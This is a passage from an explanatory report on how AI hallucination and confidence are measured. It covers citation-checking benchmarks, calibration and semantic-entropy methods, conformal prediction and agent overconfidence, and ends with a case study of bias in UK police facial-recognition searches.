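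Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that language models no longer hallucinate, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Results on some older tests come close to supporting this claim, but those tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5-thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and about 3% of that benchmark is faulty. Vectara, a software company that runs a hallucination leaderboard, has replaced its original dataset with a larger and harder one.

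Researchers in Switzerland and Germany released HalluHard, a deliberately difficult benchmark, in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 on legal cases, 250 on research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

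In the three domains with citations, the evaluators sample up to five claims from each response. A language model with web search looks for each cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For instance, one response included the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper is real, but its questions must have answers that don't change over time. Coding answers rarely have citations, so the judge reads the whole response and fails it if it contains any made-up package, import or function.

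To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains, along with all 200 on coding. These are the hallucination rates for the two models that they tested with and without search:

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
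| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of all the systems tested. The average is an odd measure, though, because it combines three percentages of claims with one percentage of whole responses. It also doesn't show that search made results slightly worse for Opus in coding and for GPT-5.2 in law.

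More reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on the legal questions from 46.4% with none to 28.8% with a little, though the rate rose to 33.5% at medium effort before dropping to 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to make errors. In the domains with citations, rates rose in later turns, partly because models reused their own incorrect references.

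The judge is a language model, so its accuracy limits these figures. On about 120 research claims, its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 97.0% of the time for references and 87.9% for content, where the humans agreed with each other only 92.5% of the time. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore be judging error, but a drop from 84% to 30% is far too large for the judge's errors to explain.

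### What search fixed

With search, Opus's rate of reference errors on research questions fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, or 32 percentage points, and its rate of content errors fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, or 54 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that search greatly reduces bad references while unsupported content remains a problem. The Decoder writes that content errors fell much less than reference errors, which is true only as a proportion of the starting rate.

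The two failures overlap, because a claim that cites a nonexistent paper will usually fail on content as well. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source and misreport it. For research questions, that gives:

| System | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported content | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
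| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references for both models. It also halved Opus's share of claims that misreport a real source, but hardly changed GPT-5.2's.

A model can produce a valid reference from the real title and working link in a search result, but it has to read the document to get the details right. Many research papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages while GPT retrieved more research papers, which probably explains much of the difference between the two models. A user who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining hallucinations.

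These models have since had several successors, so 30% is a poor estimate of what the best current system would score.

### AA-Omniscience: short answers with an exit

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

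Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* nevertheless showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 in November 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, which is some evidence that developers hadn't trained on the public set.

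The company's "hallucination rate" is the rate per question not answered correctly, which was 87.5% for model A and 20% for model B. Partial answers count in the denominator along with abstentions. Two of the leaders turn out to resemble A and B. The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 58.6% | about 4.6% | 11% | 54 |
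| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but its hallucination rate of 69% is about six times Carbon's. This rate differs from the share of answers that are false, which is about 24% for Fable and about 7% for Carbon, counting only answers that are clearly right or wrong.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Tom's Hardware also reports Google's claim that Carbon reduced unsupported claims twice as much as Argon did. Both results could be true, because a model can stay closer to its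 sources while being less likely to decline questions it can't answer from memory.

A low hallucination rate alone is no reason to choose a model, because a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Artificial Analysis includes some of this in its main ranking, which goes part of the way towards what Kalai and colleagues want. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. Model B would earn 9.0 index points from these two measures and model A 6.6, so bluffing no longer earns the higher score. But if model A correctly answered all five questions it had left blank, its hallucination rate would rise to 100% and its points would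 fall to 6.5. Right minus wrong avoids this flaw because every extra correct answer raises the score.

### Why the two tests disagree

The scores of 60% for Opus 4.5 on HalluHard and 11% for Carbon on AA-Omniscience do not show that hallucination fell by four-fifths within a year. They come from different benchmarks, so they would not be comparable even if the models were the same.

HalluHard measures the share of a model's claims that are false or unsupported, and gives no credit for leaving a question unanswered. The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the rate of wrong answers per attempted question, about 7% for Carbon and 24% for Fable. HalluHard also counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, whereas AA-Omniscience has no citations to check and compares each answer with a known correct one.

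The form of the question also matters. A model can easily answer "I don't know" when asked for one date. A request to discuss how a class of cancer drugs works, with sources, calls for several paragraphs and dozens of details, and a model can know most of the subject but invent some of those details. Fan and colleagues saw much more abstention on their own short questions than in the long conversations.

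HalluHard would be more useful to a law firm that wants memos with citations, and AA-Omniscience to a company building a quiz app or another tool that gives brief answers from memory.

### Legal documents and transcripts

Hallucination also occurs outside conversation. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, agents prepare legal documents in 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. A panel of three judges marks each document against a list of criteria, and the evaluators check it against the source files. A document that meets every criterion but contains one material hallucination gets no credit.

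This rule scores the whole document, which is much stricter than scoring each claim. If a memo makes 50 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, the memo has a 39.5% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. A lawyer who has to sign the memo cares about the rate per memo, not the rate per claim.

Speech transcription has the opposite problem, because its usual score makes an invention look minor. The recording is the source, so a sentence that nobody spoke is a hallucination under the support standard. Evaluators commonly report the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If a program adds a ten-word sentence about a drug allergy to the transcript of a 1,000-word medical consultation, that adds 1% to the word error rate, the same as writing "a" for "the" ten times. To tell these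 errors apart, a hospital has to count invented passages separately. Its test recordings should also include long pauses, because any words transcribed there are made up.

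## Uncertainty and whether confidence can be trusted

Penalties for wrong answers and the cost rule for alarms both rely on a confidence score, which is meant to estimate how likely an output is to be correct. This score can also be wrong, so evaluators have to test it separately from the answers.

### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

Suppose four weather models each give a 50% chance of rain on Monday. For Tuesday, two of them give 100% and two give 0%. The average forecast is 50% on both days. The shared forecast for Monday reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the world and remains however much a model learns. The conflicting forecasts for Tuesday reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned. At least two of Tuesday's forecasts are wrong, and more data might show which.

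Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula for separating the two. In words, it is

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

A 50–50 forecast has 1 bit of uncertainty and a fully certain forecast has 0 bits, so Monday's total is 1 + 0 and Tuesday's is 0 + 1.

The formula is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a company usually runs one model and has no others to compare it with. The second term is then zero, and all the uncertainty appears to come from the world, even when the model lacks a fact. The distinction still matters, because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses, and a single confidence number doesn't show which response is needed. If a request is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user meant, but if the model lacks a fact, it should search for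 it or pass the question on.

A driverless car faces both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Abstraction Engineering* (2024) gives pedestrians' actions and contradictory lane markings as examples of aleatoric uncertainty. More training won't reveal whether a particular pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

Cummings identifies three sources of uncertainty in a system: the environment, such as the weather; the behaviour of people inside and outside the system; and the AI's blind spots. Engineers have long had to deal with the first two. In slides for a later talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) includes design and operation under human behaviour. The fatal Uber crash in Arizona involved both, along with a blind spot in the vision system.

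Of the three, blind spots are the hardest to detect from a confidence score. The bear detector that relied on snow might label a husky in a snowdrift a bear with 99% confidence, because it learned to associate snow with bears.

### Three measures of confidence

A calibrated system is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure how far a system falls short of this, evaluators sort its answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. They compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps:

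calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Calculating it doesn't require grouping answers into bins.

Discriminative power is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators usually measure it with the AUROC. With right answers as the positive cases, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

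These three hypothetical systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

| Confidence the system reports | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 100% on the 60 right answers, 90% on the 40 wrong ones | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 |

The first system, from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. A person with time to check 40 of them could only pick at random. The third system is badly overconfident, but the same person could catch every mistake by checking all the answers with confidence below 100%.

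Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discriminative power. A developer can repair the third system by looking at past cases and relabelling 90% as 0%, but relabelling cannot repair the first system because it gives every answer the same number.

The Brier score mixes the two properties:

Brier score = calibration penalty − separation + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Separation is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy. The second system's Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. The third's is 0.324 − 0.24 + 0.24, or about 0.32, so it ranks last despite its perfect separation. Rabanser and colleagues use all three measures for agents, so calibration and separation don't have to be inferred from one number.

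Measured calibration error also depends on how evaluators group answers into bins by confidence. Lin and colleagues warn that changing the number of bins, or giving each bin the same number of answers instead of the same range of confidence, can change which method ranks first. Small samples also tend to inflate the measured error.

### Accuracy and calibration rankings

Suppose two models report 100% confidence in every answer, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.40, so the first appears much better calibrated, although neither model's confidence scores help identify which answers might be wrong.

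Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that this problem is widespread. If a model reports the same confidence q for every answer and has accuracy a, then

calibration error = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a × (1 − 2q)

For an overconfident model with q above 0.5, both fall as accuracy rises, even though the model's confidence never changes. In 40 comparisons between pairs of open models, larger leads in accuracy tended to come with larger apparent leads in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.67, which is negative because a lower calibration error is better.

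Yang and colleagues propose three ways to control for accuracy:

- Compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.
- Give the more accurate model's wrong answers extra weight until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's.
- Have both models rate the same pool of candidate answers.

In the example, the second method weights each of the stronger model's 90 right answers by 2/3 and each of its 10 wrong answers by 4. The model's weighted accuracy is then 60% and its calibration error 0.40, the same as the weaker model's.

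The team compared small models with large ones, and models that reason at length with the same models answering directly. The model with the lower ordinary calibration error also ranked better under all three methods in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons. This figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because a ranking could reverse under any of the three methods, and the third measures something other than a model's confidence in its own answers.

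Reweighting can also unfairly penalize the more accurate model. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Reweighted to 60% accuracy, it has a calibration error of 0.30, while a model that always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time has an error of zero. A reversal in ranking therefore shows that the original ranking depended on accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the less accurate model better estimates whether its own answers are right. Anyone who will use a model's confidence without adjusting it should still look at the ordinary calibration error, because that is the error they will face.

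### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier usually produces a score for each label. A language model produces a probability for each successive word or piece of a word, and evaluators can combine these into a measure for the whole answer. The most common measure is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words in the answer. Perplexity takes little computation but requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. It also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may give nearly all of its probability to answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but divide that probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

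Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. This can be done with any chatbot, but Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make models more overconfident and their stated confidence less reliable. A variant is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the confidence.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made this precise by comparing meanings instead of words. Their method samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. In the simplest version, as *HalluScan* (2026) writes it, the share of samples in cluster k is p_k, and

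semantic entropy = −(p_1 × ln p_1 + p_2 × ln p_2 + …)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. If eight mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, it is 0.50. If all ten mean different things, it is 2.30. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would have an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three samples.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for the method that uses the probability of "True". The clustering sometimes went wrong. For example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

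A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy measures only how consistent a model's answers are. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations in the narrow sense, which excludes consistent errors like this one.

The models in those tests are now old, and sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work on probes, small programs that estimate uncertainty from a model's internal state without repeated sampling.

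### Confidence in systems that look things up

Many chatbots retrieve documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) tested whether perplexity can detect claims that the documents don't support. They used four fairly small open models and two sets of questions, for eight combinations.

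In the first test, a model planted an unsupported detail, such as a wrong name or date, in an answer. The altered answers were matched with faithful ones of similar length, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by measuring length. Perplexity separated the two well, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.91. Semantic entropy did worse in six of the eight combinations, although planted errors may favour perplexity, because they are words the model would have been unlikely to choose.

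The second test used errors that arose naturally when the system retrieved only one passage. In two combinations, the AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200. A value below 0.5 means that unsupported answers tended to look more certain than supported ones. The lower figure is imprecise because only 7 of those 100 answers were supported, but its 95% confidence interval reaches only about 0.40. With two passages, both values rose to about 0.75.

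Ansari and Agrahari's explanation is that the model sometimes fills a gap in the passage with a fact it learned in training. A well-learned fact may get a high probability even though the passage never mentions it. Some of these answers could be true, and in those cases perplexity may be a fair guide to whether the answer is true but not to whether the passage supports it.

The third test used 875 answers that people had checked for unsupported claims. The average AUROC was 0.584 for perplexity and 0.643 for a score that combined perplexity with two other probability measures and the distance in meaning between the answer and the documents. One of those measures, the average word probability, reached 0.632 alone, so combining it with the others added very little.

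The four models hadn't written these 875 answers, so the test measured the probability each model assigned to another model's text. A model's confidence in its own answers might detect hallucinations better. Still, buyers should be wary of a hallucination detector that its vendor has tested only on planted errors.

### Answering only when confident

The simplest way to use confidence is selective prediction. The system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

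Suppose a system answers ten test questions. In order of confidence, the results are:

- right at 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85
- wrong at 0.80
- right at 0.75 and 0.65
- wrong at 0.60
- right at 0.50
- wrong at 0.40

An evaluator tries different thresholds and counts what is left:

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 0 of 7 |
| 0.65 | 70% | 14.3% | 1 of 7 |
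| 0.80 | 50% | 20% | 3 of 7 |
| 0.85 | 40% | 0% | 3 of 7 |

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk usually falls as coverage falls, but it can rise over short stretches. Here it rises between thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 because the system was confident about one of its mistakes. The developer should confirm the 0% risk at a threshold of 0.85 on fresh cases, because ten questions are weak evidence.

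The system that always reports 60% can't use a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain, because any threshold makes it answer everything or nothing. Yona and colleagues argue from this that removing hallucinations takes discriminative power as well as good calibration. They find that AUROCs in published tests on factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%, and this share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

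The 5% appears to be the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly. If so, on 100 questions the model would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and leave 59 blank. About 12% of the answers it gave would be wrong, so a user would still have to be careful.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to separate truth from error perfectly. They point to programs that detect false statements on one kind of question but fail on others, and to models that learn to confess to deliberate rule-breaking but not to hallucinations. Other researchers think that models represent what is true and that better tools will find that representation. The AUROCs in the paper come largely from models that are now several generations old. Gemini 4 Carbon later answered about 58.6% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 4.6% incorrectly, which is hard to reconcile with very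 poor discriminative power. But those two figures aren't enough to calculate its AUROC, because they don't show how many right answers the model withheld.

### Hedging as an alternative to abstaining

Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers. If it abstains on all of them, it avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 correct answers. Yona and colleagues would have it give all 100 answers and say that it is unsure. They redefine hallucination as confident error, so a suitably hedged wrong answer doesn't count. This is close to the definition used in this report.

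Hedging every answer would be as uninformative as always reporting 60%. Yona and colleagues therefore call for "faithful uncertainty", in which the wording of each answer matches the model's internal confidence in it. The model should say "I'm sure" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" when it might well give a conflicting one. An evaluator can test this by repeating the question, without knowing the right answer. Faithful uncertainty is more attainable than never being wrong, because the model has to match its words to its own confidence rather than to the facts.

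Faithful uncertainty, like semantic entropy, misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model that keeps repeating a falsehood would state it confidently and still count as faithful. Yona and colleagues call these cases honest mistakes and expect that only better knowledge will remove them.

They also discuss the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a hedge can be limited to, for example, one date or one line of code, and needn't interfere with the rest of the answer. This seems right for a lawyer who can look up a doubtful citation. It helps less when the user can't check, because the 40 wrong answers are still there.

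Training a model to hedge is also difficult. If the training examples teach it to answer "I don't know" about a fact it already knows or later learns, it learns to express false doubt. It might also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which could be mistaken for self-knowledge. The position paper cites early attempts, but its simulation concerns abstention, so the remedy is still largely untested.

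### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and gives a probability to each of three labels: pneumonia, bronchitis and healthy. A hospital wants sets that contain the correct label at least 80% of the time. It proceeds as follows:

1. It takes nine past cases that the program didn't train on and calculates an error score for each: 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct label.
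2. It sorts the scores. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. It multiplies the target by the number of cases plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and takes the eighth score, 0.60. (If the result isn't a whole number, it rounds up.)
4. For a new patient, it keeps every label whose error score would be 0.60 or less, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.40.

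Suppose a program's prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. If the program gives a patient 90% for pneumonia, 7% for bronchitis and 3% for healthy, the set contains only pneumonia. If the probabilities are 48%, 42% and 10%, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis, so a doctor knows to distinguish between those two. If no label reaches 40%, the set is empty, and the hospital should treat that as a sign of an unusual case.

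The guarantee holds if the new patient resembles the other nine, because the new error score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are put in order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct label. Ties can only raise that chance. The program doesn't have to be accurate, and its probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but a bad program produces larger sets. A set with all three labels always includes the correct one but gives the doctor no information.

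The 80% is an average over patients and over possible choices of the nine past cases. With so few cases, the rate at one hospital could be well above or below 80%. The average also doesn't guarantee 80% coverage for each patient or group. If 90% of patients have 85% coverage and the other 10% have only 35%, the overall figure is still 80%. A hospital that cares about the smaller group has to check that group's coverage separately, or run the procedure on that group alone with enough cases from it.

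The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the ten cases, old and new, is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the program may do worse on the new images, and the sets may contain the correct label much less than 80% of the time. The procedure doesn't detect this, so the hospital has to keep checking the true diagnoses. Language models pose another problem because an open question has no short list of possible answers to go through. Lin and colleagues add that exchangeability fails within an agent's task, because each step depends on what the agent did before.

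### Confidence partway through a task

An agent may take dozens of steps, and a supervisor wants to know during the task whether it is going wrong. Lin and colleagues asked agents to estimate at every step how likely they were to complete the task successfully. They used HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several articles and agents have up to six steps, and ALFWorld, where agents have up to 50 steps to do simulated household chores. Each gap in the table is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

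| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the task | Gap late in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Every model was more overconfident late in the task than early. Long runs often fail. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77.1% of the runs that ended after three steps but only 13.3% of those that reached the step limit. Its confidence estimates evidently didn't fall enough to reflect this.

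A single calibration score can hide how errors change during a task. Qwen2.5-32B's calibration error over all steps was 0.125, which combines confidence estimates that were too low at the start with estimates that were too high at the end. A standard correction fitted to all the steps together cut the error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Evaluators should therefore report the gap between confidence and accuracy at each stage of a task.

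Lin and colleagues also compared the agent's estimates with a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, the formula had a lower calibration error (0.046) and nearly the same AUROC (0.562, against 0.591 for the agent). Gemini's estimates ranked its runs better than the formula did, but were much worse calibrated. An agent's stated confidence is worth collecting only if it improves on a step count, which requires no extra model output.

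Lin and colleagues present these experiments as illustrations of a method. Three of the four models are small by current standards, and the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has since had successors and its late figure rests on only 13 estimates. But the direction was the same in all four runs, and the ALFWorld runs are long enough to show how failures begin. In the 201 runs in which Qwen3.5-9B made a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through on average. The agent's average confidence in that action was 86%, and only 10% of those runs succeeded. A supervisor who stepped in only when confidence fell below 50% would probably have missed most of those first mistakes.

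## How improving one property can worsen another

A supervisor who steps in whenever an agent's confidence falls below 90% will catch more mistakes than one who waits until it falls below 50%, but will also interrupt more runs that are going well. Many changes to a learned system similarly improve one property while worsening another, and what a developer can do about the tradeoff depends on its cause.

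| Source of the trade-off | Example | What relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | If two groups have different base rates, equal precision and equal miss rates force unequal false positive rates | Equal base rates, perfect prediction, or dropping one of the criteria |
| Fixed information | Raising a threshold cuts false alarms and adds misses | A program that ranks cases better, or better inputs |
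| Training method | Training an image classifier to resist attacks makes it worse on ordinary images | Another training method, or more data |

An arithmetic trade-off applies to every possible system, while a threshold trade-off applies only to one program with one kind of input. A buyer who thinks a threshold trade-off is unavoidable may keep adjusting the threshold for years when a better program is available. If one system beats another on both properties, on the same cases, the trade-off between those properties is not arithmetic. Failing to find such a system does not prove that the trade-off is arithmetic, since a better system may not have been built yet.

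### Police face searches in the UK

British police who have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, can search for the face in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police run about 25,000 searches a month. The software, made by Cognitec, scores how closely each photograph resembles the suspect and returns those that score above a threshold. A trained operator looks through them and passes any convincing match to an investigator.

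The best evidence on this software is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test for the Home Office. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search a collection of about 180,000 photographs, split equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the collection included another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them.

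The software had more trouble recognising that a person was absent. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer had no photograph in the collection, so any result was a false match. The table gives the share of these searches that returned one, by the group of the person searched for:

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
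| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group, but it can also make the groups look more unequal. At 0.70, searches for Black women return false matches about five times as often as searches for white women. At 0.80, the ratio rises to almost 100, even though the difference shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10. This ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women probably comes from only about one search that returned a false match.

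At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but its miss rate now differed by race. It failed to return the right person in 13.1% of searches for Black volunteers, 8.7% for white volunteers and 2.1% for Asian volunteers. All of these differences were statistically significant.

### What the police decided

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold after police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to council documents the two reporters saw, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to a month after the increase, while Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know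 how much retrospective facial recognition helps* says the council announced and withdrew the higher threshold within November 2024.

A potential match may be the wrong person, so the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many suspects the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 in 100 true matches. Suppose the police's higher setting worked as 0.90 did there, removing every false match and keeping 91.9% of the true ones. Then about 15 in 100 searches were for somebody in the database, and about 41 of every 56 results at the old setting were the wrong person. But blurred camera footage may score much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs, in which case the higher threshold discarded many real suspects. Biometric Update reports that both false positives and successful matches fell. To estimate how much of the drop came from each, the police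 could have followed up a sample of the searches that no longer returned anyone.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But according to the Home Office summary, a search at the police setting has an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database. The laboratory measured rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests the police threshold was in that range. At 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the test collection returned somebody else. The rate in police use may be higher, because the national database has about 100 times as many photographs and each one is another chance of a false match.

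Few people outside the police knew about this at the time. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of it more than a year later, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The official defence is that people check every result. In November 2026 the police inspectorate published its findings on how well they do so. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software. Only 12 forces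 in England and Wales had audited as many searches as the rules require, and 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Because the records are so poor, the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that none occurred.

### A better program relaxes the trade-off

The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same images. In every group, at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the software found every person who was in the collection and returned nobody for those who weren't. The earlier trade-off between false matches and misses therefore came from the limits of Cognitec's program.

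Differences between groups reappear outside the range of perfect thresholds. At a threshold that allows 5% false matches overall, the false match rate is 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At a threshold that finds 95% of true matches overall, the software finds 97.4% of them for Asian volunteers, 95.2% for white volunteers and 92.5% for Black volunteers. Poor camera footage or a much larger database could narrow the range of perfect thresholds or eliminate it, so the police still need to test the software on their own cases.

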